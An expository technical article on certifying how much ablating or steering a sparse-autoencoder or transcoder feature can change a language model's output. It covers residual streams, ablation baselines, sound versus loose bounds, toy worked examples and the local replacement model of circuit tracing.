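# Certifying how much a dictionary feature changes a language model's output

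## Features, transcoders and certificates: the background

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, meaning its weights and the numbers they produce as the network runs. Researchers studying language models often split a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of "features", hoping that each matches something a person would recognise, such as Polish surnames. They then switch one feature off, or turn it up, and look at how the model's predictions change. If Polish surnames become less likely when their feature is off, the researchers conclude that the feature helps to produce them.

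That conclusion rests on the prompts somebody tried, which is weak evidence for anyone who wants to make a model safer this way. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) describes the usual routine, which is to run the edited model on held-out prompts, check that it has lost the unwanted skill and kept unrelated ones, and then ship it. But jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get around safety training, work by using inputs outside the range that the training and tests covered. A small, recent literature therefore tries to compute a limit on how much an edit to a model's internals can change its output, and to prove that the limit holds for untested inputs.

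### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Almost all current language models are transformers, and interpretability researchers mostly use the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

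In that picture the model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then updates the vector. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, small networks with one hidden layer) work on each position separately. Neither sort overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

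$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Here $\text{Attn}(x)$ also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. The running vector at a token position, called the residual stream, equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model normalizes this vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

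Because each layer adds its output to the stream, we can speak of one component's contribution. If a component adds a vector $v$, a researcher can subtract $v$ and run the remaining layers again. The effect on those layers is harder to predict, because attention shifts, MLPs respond nonlinearly, and normalization divides by a number that depends on everything in the stream. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their account, arguing that one can merge it into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. That is reasonable for an explanation, but the variable scaling complicates a proof, because removing one vector changes the number that divides all the others.

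### Why not just read the neurons?

Inside an MLP layer the computation is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of the inner vector $\sigma(W_1x+b_1)$ is a neuron. It takes a high value when $x$ contains a certain pattern, and it then adds a multiple of its own fixed direction, a column of $W_2$, to the stream.

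Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on seemingly unrelated things, so neurons are a less natural unit of study than they first appear. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts share neurons and have directions that are only nearly perpendicular. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

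The case against neurons weakened a good deal during 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features meant to replace them. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire, and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is unconvinced, because understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee that the picture is complete.

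The dispute matters less for bounding effects. A neuron, like a learned feature, has an activation and an output direction, so bounding the effect of removing it is the same kind of problem. Neurons also have an advantage, because they are parts of the model itself, whereas a learned feature belongs to an approximation of it. A bound on one feature doesn't require a full account of the network either. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which spent years pursuing such an account, has moved its main effort to nearer-term safety work.

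### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Most interpretability tools still don't use neurons, and many use features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, separate network that researchers train on activations they have collected from the language model. It has two halves:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat h$ of $h$ from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the size of $z$, which keeps most entries at zero. Each entry corresponds to one dictionary feature. The feature's activation $z_i$ measures how strongly it is present, and its decoder direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$,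 is the vector it adds to the reconstruction, scaled by $z_i$.

Barez and colleagues say the standard dictionary has four to eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions. In the variant that fixes the number of active features, that number is commonly between 32 and 150. They also report that training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points often reproduces fewer than half of the features. A feature therefore belongs to one particular dictionary, and a proof about it is a proof about that dictionary's encoder and decoder vectors. The proof does not establish whether another dictionary would contain a similar feature.

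An autoencoder on an MLP layer's output lists what the output contains. It leaves open how the layer got there. Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the first to explore in depth, address this by changing the training target. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input $x$ and tries to produce the MLP layer's output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

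The training loss is $\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z(x)\rVert_1$, where a larger $\lambda$ pushes training harder towards few active features. The equations look almost the same as the autoencoder's, but the transcoder can replace the MLP when the model runs. The model's output will then differ somewhat, because the transcoder never matches the MLP perfectly.

Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because of a weakness in single-prompt experiments. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames makes some later feature fire. Would English surnames do the same? Are there prompts on which the Polish feature is active and the later one stays silent? With autoencoders the MLP lies between the two features, and the strength of the link changes with every input. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in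 a later layer is

$$z_i(x)\,\bigl(d_i \cdot e_j\bigr)$$

where $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. Anyone can compute the second from the weights, once, for all prompts. It settles only part of the Polish-surname worry, because other features can push the later one up or down at the same time, but a fixed quantity of this kind is what a proof can get hold of.

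Transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each method on the small open model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 for the autoencoder. Anthropic (2025) later built on cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers, and used separate "error nodes" to track what the transcoder missed.

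### Ablation and steering

Two operations do most of the experimental work. Write $h$ for the activation that a researcher edits, $z_i$ for feature $i$'s activation on the current input, and $d_i$ for its decoder direction. Ablation takes the feature's contribution out:

$$h \leftarrow h - z_i\, d_i$$

Steering adds a chosen multiple $\alpha$ of the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, d_i$$

Ablation means setting $z_i$ to zero. Some researchers use another baseline, such as the feature's average activation, and subtract only the difference between $z_i$ and that baseline. Researchers also differ on how to treat the part of $h$ that the dictionary failed to rebuild. The formula above leaves it in place, but feeding the decoder's output back into the model discards it, which adds a second change besides the intended one.

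Ablation is steering with $\alpha = -z_i$, so the size of the perturbation varies from prompt to prompt and is zero where the feature is inactive. Steering with a fixed $\alpha$ applies the same perturbation everywhere, including on text where the feature would not normally be active. Bounding an ablation therefore requires first bounding how active the feature can get, while the size of a steering perturbation is already known because $\alpha$ is chosen in advance.

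Experiments typically cover few cases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tests each selected feature only on the prompt that activates it most, and measures the change in one logit. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) covers more, reporting 303 ablations in Pythia-410M. It uses a formula to predict how much each ablation would change the model's output probabilities, and the predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.997. This is good reason to trust the formula on a similar prompt, but the correlation does not bound the effect of an ablation that has not been measured.

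### Certificates, and how they can be poor

A certificate is a computed bound that is guaranteed to hold either for every input in a stated set or with a stated probability over a stated distribution of inputs.

If a bookshop packs twelve different books to a parcel and the heaviest book in stock weighs 2 kg, no parcel can weigh more than 24 kg. The shop can work this out without weighing any parcels, and the bound also holds for parcels not yet packed. If the twelve heaviest books weigh 15 kg together, the true worst case is 15 kg. The 24 kg bound is sound because it does not understate the worst case, but it is loose by 9 kg. If a clerk weighs fifty parcels and takes the heaviest weight, 11 kg, as the limit, that bound is unsound, even if no heavier parcel turns up all year.

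Whether a loose bound is a problem depends on what the shop needs to know. If the courier refuses anything above 30 kg, the 24 kg bound is enough to show that it will take every parcel. If the courier's limit is 20 kg, the bound can't show this, even though every parcel would pass. Verification researchers call a method sound but incomplete when it never certifies a falsehood but can fail to certify a truth. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of neural networks, describes that failure as a "don't know" state. A bound of 600 kg, for a van that holds 500 kg in all, would be true but vacuous, because it rules out no weight the van could carry.

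Vacuous bounds are easy to prove for neural networks. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so a proof that ablating a feature changes some token's probability by at most 1 gives no information. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves minimum accuracies for models and measures a proof's tightness by the ratio of the proved accuracy to the true one. When the true worst case is unknown, as it often is, Uddin and colleagues search for inputs that break a claimed bound. The true worst case must then lie between the bound they have proved and the bounds the search has disproved. A wide gap leaves the worst case uncertain, and may be due to the proof method rather than the model.

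A sound verifier usually proves claims about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. The deployed network rounds, so the proof may not hold for it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this difference to build networks that mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. In their exact proofs on small networks, Uddin and colleagues account for rounding by proving key claims with a margin larger than the rounding error.

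### Fifty prompts and the next one

If ablating a feature lowers a certain token's logit on each of 50 prompts, those results alone don't guarantee that it will lower the logit on another prompt.

Those 50 results alone don't establish anything about other inputs. The feature might act through a later neuron that behaves differently on a narrow class of inputs, and 50 prompts can easily miss that class. Uddin and colleagues proved that this can happen in small ReLU networks with continuous inputs. For any finite list of test inputs, they can construct a network in which an ablation appears to remove a skill at every tested point while the skill survives in a gap between them. In one of their examples, the skill appears to be gone at all 40,401 points of a test grid. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either if the procedure is deterministic and uses only outputs.

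Those two conditions point to the ways out. A researcher can look at more than outputs, and use the weights to reason about all inputs in some set $S$ together. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the logit in the unmodified run on prompt $x$ minus the logit in the ablated run, so that a fall in the logit is a positive number. A worst-case certificate then has the form

$$\Delta(x) \ge c \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

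If prompt 51 belongs to $S$, its logit is guaranteed to fall by at least $c$. It is difficult to find a set large enough to matter and a method that yields a $c$ above zero.

A statistical certificate instead bounds an average over a fixed distribution $D$ of prompts, such as the mean of $\Delta(x)$ or the share of prompts on which the logit fails to fall. The researcher must draw the 50 prompts independently at random from $D$. If the logit falls on all 50, the researcher can state with 95 percent confidence that the share of failures is at most about 5.8 percent, because a higher share would make 50 successes in a row less than 5 percent likely. This method needs no access to the weights and works as well for large models as for small ones. The bound does not cover prompts chosen in other ways, such as by a person looking for a jailbreak.

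## What exactly is to be bounded

Suppose a researcher runs a language model $M$ on a prompt $x$, then runs it again with an intervention $I$, such as switching off one dictionary feature. The downstream effect of $I$ is some output quantity $g$ in the unmodified run minus the same quantity in the modified run:

$$\Delta(x) = g\bigl(M(x)\bigr) - g\bigl(M_I(x)\bigr)$$

A positive effect means that the intervention lowered $g$. Some papers subtract the other way round, among them *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), so it pays to check the sign before comparing two results. A certificate confines the effect between two numbers:

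$$\ell \le \Delta(x) \le u \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

Anyone who wants a bound has to choose the intervention, the output quantity and the set of inputs $S$, and decide whether the claim covers all of $S$ or only an average over it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit, although their results depend on them. An exploratory experiment can still be useful when these choices are implicit, but a proof has to state them, because a theorem about one intervention doesn't apply to a different one.

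### Choosing the intervention

Write $z$ for the feature's activation at a token position and $d$ for its decoder direction. The common interventions add different vectors to the model's activations there:

| Intervention | Vector added | Where the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $-z\,d$ | no change |
| Mean ablation | $(r-z)\,d$, with $r$ the feature's average activation | adds $r\,d$ |
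| Resample ablation | $(z'-z)\,d$, with $z'$ from another, random prompt | adds $z'd$ |
| Additive steering | $\alpha\,d$ | adds $\alpha\,d$ |
| Multiplicative steering | $(c-1)\,z\,d$ | no change |

The length of the added vector is a poor guide to its effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation. Ablating the feature that the selection method they were testing ranked first for this kind of question barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the perturbation was only a quarter as large.

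The effect to be bounded also depends on which token positions are ablated. Guo and colleagues ablated at every position except the first, whereas *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports ablations at the final position only. These interventions can have very different effects. In 213 of the 548 feature-task pairs for which Guo and colleagues estimated a non-negligible ablation effect, the feature was inactive at the final position, so ablating it only there would do nothing. A proof that this ablation has no side effects would be correct but useless to anyone planning to remove the feature everywhere.

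### Choosing the output quantity

The simplest choice for $g$ is the logit of one token. But adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a token's logit can fall without the token becoming less likely. The logit margin, which is the right answer's logit minus a rival's, avoids this problem. Its sign also determines which of the two answers the model ranks higher. If the margin is 3 and a certificate shows that ablation reduces it by at most 2, the right answer still ranks above that rival.

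A researcher studying side effects may care about all tokens at once. A divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two runs' output distributions are, so it replaces the subtraction in the formula. It is never negative, and a bound on it can show that an ablation did little, but not whether a particular token became more or less likely.

Task scores such as accuracy are closer to what people want to know, but they change in discrete steps. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), GPT-2 had to complete sentences with the right one of two names. Ablating 15 features together lowered the average logit margin from 3.71 to 3.33, about a tenth. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98.4 percent, because the margin on most prompts was large enough to stay positive after the drop. Whether those 15 features seem to matter somewhat or hardly at all therefore depends on which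 measure is used.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

A toy model with two numbers in its residual stream, $h_1$ and $h_2$, shows how badly a single test can mislead. Its output is

$$y = h_1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$$

The feature writes $h_1=1$, and ablation sets $h_1=0$. The other number, $h_2$, stands for the rest of the context and can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With the feature on, the first ReLU receives $h_2$ and the second receives $1-h_2$. Neither is negative, so both pass through unchanged:

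$$y = 1 + 2h_2 - 2(1-h_2) = 4h_2 - 1$$

With the feature off, the ReLUs receive $h_2-1$ and $-h_2$. Neither is positive, so both give zero, and $y=0$. The effect of the ablation is therefore

$$\Delta(h_2) = 4h_2 - 1$$

which runs from $-1$ at $h_2=0$ to $3$ at $h_2=1$. A researcher who tests at $h_2=0.5$ measures an effect of 1, and might reasonably report that the feature raises the output by 1. At $h_2=1$ it raises the output by three times as much, and below $h_2=0.25$ it lowers it.

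More careful testing at the same point wouldn't reveal this, because at $h_2=0.5$ the two ReLU terms always cancel and the output equals $h_1$ exactly. A researcher who tries twenty strengths there will see a straight line.

Gradients don't give a guaranteed bound either. A first-order estimate multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the output at the unmodified activation. That slope is 1 for every $h_2$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1 in all of those contexts. Guo and colleagues distinguish this estimate from the finite effect, which is the change that actually happens. In the four language models they studied, the estimate had the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. But when they steered by five times a feature's maximum activation, it was off by more than half in most cases. The estimate is still useful for choosing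 what to test.

Effects that reverse with context also occur in real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studies steering Llama 2-7B-Chat by adding a learned direction to its activations. Such directions shift many behaviours as intended on average, but Braun notes that on some samples they have no effect or the opposite effect.

### Where proof begins

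Running the model on one prompt with and without a fixed intervention gives the intervention's effect exactly, apart from rounding. Doing this for fifty prompts takes a hundred forward passes. A proof is needed only when the input or the strength of the intervention can take too many values to test them all.

Even when only the feature's strength varies, testing both ends of a range doesn't bound the change in output between them. In the toy model with $h_2=0.2$, the output is $-0.2$ with the feature fully on and $0$ with it off, but $0.2$ when $h_1=0.2$. Turning the feature most of the way down therefore changes the output by twice as much as removing it.

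*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines a guarantee for each kind of variation. It studies circuits in image models, which are subnetworks that supposedly account for some behaviour. One definition fixes the values that replace everything outside the circuit and lets the input range over a continuous region. The other fixes a finite list of inputs and lets the replacement values range over everything the network could produce on inputs from a region. Both require the circuit's output to stay within a set tolerance of the full model's. A single proof can also let the input and the replacement values vary together.

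When the inputs vary, a bound for "every" input may cover every point of a region or every prompt. The region is usually a box or ball of activation vectors or token embeddings, and it contains infinitely many points, most of which match no text. The set of prompts is finite if prompts have a maximum length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. A claim about a distribution of prompts instead bounds an average or a failure rate, so it allows exceptions.

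A proof for a region covers infinitely many points, but the only prompt whose embeddings lie inside the region may be the one at its centre, in which case the proof covers only noise around that prompt. In a small transformer that Uddin and colleagues certified, swapping a single token moves the embedding more than 300 times as far as the certified region extends. They also point out that a claim that holds on several regions holds on their union, so a researcher can cover a large set piece by piece.

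### "At most" and "at least"

Someone worried about side effects needs an upper bound on how much the feature can change a given output in either direction. In the toy model, the best such bound is 3. A looser proof might only give 5. If the output is a margin of 6, either bound is enough to show that the ablation cannot overturn the answer.

Someone who thinks that a feature drives a behaviour needs a lower bound on its effect, which guarantees that removing the feature always lowers the output by at least a given amount. Over the whole range of contexts, the toy model has no positive lower bound, since the effect is zero at $h_2=0.25$ and negative below that. If $h_2$ stays between 0.5 and 1, the effect is at least 1. But a loose proof is much less useful here, because a method that is off by 1.5 would give a lower bound of $-0.5$, which doesn't even establish the direction of the effect.

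A positive lower bound also doesn't show that the feature is special. Any perturbation of that size at that place might have done as much damage, and the "size-matched null" in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tests for this possibility. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* includes a similar control. Ablating the chosen features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and model, always by more than the average for random sets of equally active features. A certificate could include such a control by also bounding the effect of random directions.

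A large effect also does not mean that the behaviour has gone. Uddin and colleagues argue that a skill can survive a large change in the output, and that a small change can damage something else. Their removal claims therefore require an output that was positive throughout a region to be zero or less throughout it after the edit. They prove that no finite set of deterministic tests on outputs alone can establish this. The toy model meets the requirement for $h_2$ between 0.5 and 1, where the output lies between 1 and 3 before the ablation and is exactly 0 afterwards.

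### Ablated to what?

That last result depends on setting $h_1$ to zero. Suppose the feature is on in half of the reference prompts, so that its average is 0.5, and the researcher uses mean ablation. The ablated output and the effect are then both $2h_2-0.5$, which ranges from $-0.5$ to $1.5$. The claim "ablation changes the output by at most 2" is now true, although it was false under zero ablation. The removal claim, which held under zero ablation, now fails because the ablated output is still 1.5 at $h_2=1$.

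As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resample ablation inserts different activations and averages their effects. If the toy feature is on in only a quarter of prompts, then at $h_2=0.25$ mean ablation gives an effect of $-0.25$ and resampling gives an average effect of 0. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that both methods delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant. If all the reference prompts are in English, for example, they leave in place a component's constant signal that the text is English.

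The usual objection to zero ablation is that zero is arbitrary, and a network may never have seen a component output zero during training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the model needed, while "spoofing" adds misleading information, so that later layers respond to an input that isn't there. To minimize spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that hurts the model's performance least. On GPT-2's attention heads and MLP blocks, tested with the same kind of two-name sentences, this did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation and 33 percent as much as mean ablation for the median component. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero as the replacement.

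Zero is a more natural value for a dictionary feature than for an attention head, since a sparse feature is zero on most inputs. Setting the feature to zero can still produce an unnatural combination of activations if the rest of the residual stream implies that the feature should be active.

The choice of baseline sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on school mathematics problems by about 41 percent when their outputs were replaced with zeros and 36 percent when they were replaced with means. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, repeated their zero-ablation experiments with means and reached the same conclusions. But these results are averages over test sets, and two interventions with similar averages can have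 quite different worst cases.

A fidelity figure applies only to the distribution of interventions used to measure it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested a pruned digit-recognition network by swapping internal values between images. The pruned network agreed with the original in 99 percent of trials when each value had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, and in 69 percent when the chance was 50 percent.

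Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that before researchers claim a finding generalises, they should state the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question) and the class of interventions it refers to. They reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half the claims could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. On their account, ablating a circuit and seeing the behaviour change supports a claim about that ablation on those prompts, but doesn't show that the circuit is the only mechanism or that the result will hold for a new jailbreak.

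Choosing a baseline is easier when certifying an edit than when explaining a model, where the right choice may stay in dispute. If the deployed model will have the feature set to zero, the proof has to bound the effect of setting it to zero, however unnatural that value is.

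## What a transcoder replacement model computes

The ablations discussed so far change a model at one layer. Many of the features that researchers now study come from cross-layer transcoders and write to several layers, so it is less obvious how to remove one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used these transcoders to build a replacement model, a simplified stand-in for a whole language model. Anyone who bounds such a feature's effect has to specify whether the bound holds for the replacement model or the original, because the two agree exactly only under narrow conditions.

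### One feature, many layers

A transformer often repeats a step over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, studied the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where the right continuation is Denmark. With an ordinary transcoder on each layer, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed the whole path into features at layer 1.

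It can do this because each feature has one encoder vector but many decoder vectors. The feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and contributes to the MLP output there and at every later layer. Write $x^\ell$ for the input to the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ for that MLP's output. The activations of the features at layer $\ell$ are

$$z^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\bigr)$$

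JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature. A feature with a threshold of 2.5 is therefore either off or active at more than 2.5, with nothing in between. The transcoder's estimate of an MLP output adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, z^k$$

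Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity loss:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_\ell \lVert \hat y^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\,\lVert d_i^\ell\rVert\, z_i^\ell\bigr)$$

Here $\lVert d_i^\ell\rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty, no matter how active it is. The penalty is therefore roughly $\lambda$ times the number of active features.

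These transcoders are very large because every feature needs a decoder vector for its own layer and each later one. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CLT-Forge* that a transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has about 27 billion parameters if each layer gets 48 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had an average of 88 features active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent, while the largest for Haiku had an average of 235 and an error of about 21.7 percent.

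### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction of it. Attention and normalization work as before. After the first replacement, the features are computed from a residual stream that earlier reconstructions have altered. The transcoder was not trained on such inputs, and errors can compound from layer to layer.

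With the 10-million-feature transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the 18-layer model's on 50 percent of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the 18-layer model was right but less than 80 percent confident, so the figure excludes easy tokens, on which agreement is probably higher.

Agreement can differ greatly on another model and other prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from that paper's tasks. Neither percentage helps much with a bound, because two models can agree on the top token while giving it quite different probabilities. They can also agree on an unmodified run, yet their outputs can change differently when someone switches a feature off.

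### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

To remove the mismatch, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate version for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. The construction has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators, and the input and output of every MLP.
2. Fix the attention patterns at their recorded values. An attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one. What a head carries across is a linear function of the vectors it takes, so with constant weights the head as a whole is linear.
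3. Fix the normalization denominators at their recorded values. Dividing by a constant is linear too.
4. Replace each MLP output with its reconstruction, and add back whatever the reconstruction missed on this prompt:

$$\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$$

The term $\varepsilon^\ell$ is an error node, one for each layer and token position. It is a constant with no inputs, so changes earlier in the network don't affect it.

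On the recorded prompt, the local replacement model matches the original exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors. If the residual stream entering a layer is the same in both, the attention heads produce the same output because they use the recorded weights. The features then have the same activations as when the errors were computed, so reconstruction plus error equals the true MLP output, and the stream entering the next layer is also the same. This holds at every layer, so the logits are the same too.

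Adding error nodes makes the replacement model match the original model exactly, however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder with random weights would give an exact match, because enormous error nodes would make up the difference between its outputs and those of the original MLPs. So the exact match is no evidence that the features explain anything.

Sometimes a trained transcoder comes close to this. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asks for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They note that poor reconstruction is unsurprising because the prompt is far from typical text. But a certificate meant to protect against jailbreaks would have to cover such prompts.

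### What an edge measures

The only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model is each feature's threshold. A feature's preactivation, the number compared with its threshold, is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph.

Take a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$, with encoder vector $e_t$. Its preactivation is $h_t = e_t \cdot x_t$, where $x_t$ is the vector it reads. Since everything between the features is now linear, $x_t$ is a sum of all the vectors that earlier parts of the network wrote, each passed through a fixed matrix:

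$$x_t = \sum_{c} J_{c,0}\, v_c \;+\; \sum_{c}\sum_{\ell<\ell_t} J_{c,\ell}\, y_c^\ell$$

Here $v_c$ is the token vector at position $c$, and $y_c^\ell$ is the MLP output at position $c$ and layer $\ell$. The matrix $J_{c,\ell}$ maps a vector added at that position and layer to its effect on the target. It is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, computed with "stop-gradients", which treat attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs as constants. Apart from the denominators, $J_{c,\ell}$ is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's matrix and the recorded attention weight.

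Now split each MLP output into its features' contributions and its error. A source feature $s$ at position $c_s$ and layer $\ell_s$, with activation $z_s$ and decoder vectors $d_s^\ell$, adds the following to the target's preactivation:

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{c_s,\ell}\; d_s^{\ell}$$

This is the weight of the edge from $s$ to $t$. A token or error node has an edge of the form $e_t^\top J v$, where $v$ is the token vector or the error. Nothing else feeds into $x_t$, so

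$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s\to t}$$

where the sum runs over features, tokens and error nodes. If a transcoder has bias terms, they add a constant. Edges into a logit have the same form, with the vector that the model uses to read off that logit in place of $e_t$. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, a single backward pass gives all the edges into one target.

The part of an edge that stays in the residual stream is close to the link that Dunefsky and colleagues computed between ordinary transcoder features. The part that goes through attention heads also depends on the attention weights recorded for the prompt, so it must be recomputed for each prompt.

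A small example shows how the pieces add up. It has one token position, no attention and no normalization, and its residual stream is a single number that starts at 2. Feature $s$ reads the stream at layer 1 and has an activation of 2. For each unit of activation it writes 0.5 to the MLP output at layer 1 and 0.4 to the one at layer 2, so the reconstructions are 1.0 and 0.8. The true MLP outputs are 1.2 and 0.7, which makes the errors 0.2 and −0.1. Feature $t$ reads the stream at layer 3 with an encoder weight of 1:

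$$h_t = \underbrace{2}_{\text{token}} + \underbrace{2\,(0.5+0.4)}_{\text{feature } s} + \underbrace{0.2 - 0.1}_{\text{errors}} = 3.9$$

The original model's stream at that point is $2 + 1.2 + 0.7$, which is also 3.9.

Even inside the local replacement model, an edge weight doesn't limit how much a feature's activation can change. Suppose $t$ has a threshold of 2.5 and a preactivation of 3.9, so its activation is also 3.9. Switching off $s$ lowers the preactivation by 1.8, the weight of the edge, to 2.1. This is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 3.9, to zero.

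### Where the exactness stops

By construction, the local replacement model matches every activation and logit of the original model on the recorded prompt without interventions, and the edges into each feature sum to its preactivation. On a different prompt, or with a feature switched off, the original model computes new attention patterns and normalization denominators, and the transcoder's error on each MLP output changes. The local replacement model keeps the recorded values of all three.

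To see the size of the resulting gap in the example, let the original MLP at layer 2 compute $\text{ReLU}(x-2.5)$. In the recorded run its input is 3.2 and its output 0.7, as before. Removing the 1.0 that $s$ contributes at layer 1 lowers the input to 2.2, and the MLP then outputs 0. With $s$ off, the transcoder's reconstruction at layer 2 is also 0, so the correct error is now 0, but the local replacement model still adds the recorded −0.1. It therefore gives 2.1 for the stream at layer 3, while the original model gives 2.2. The gap is only 0.1 because of the numbers I chose, and nothing in the construction keeps it small in general.

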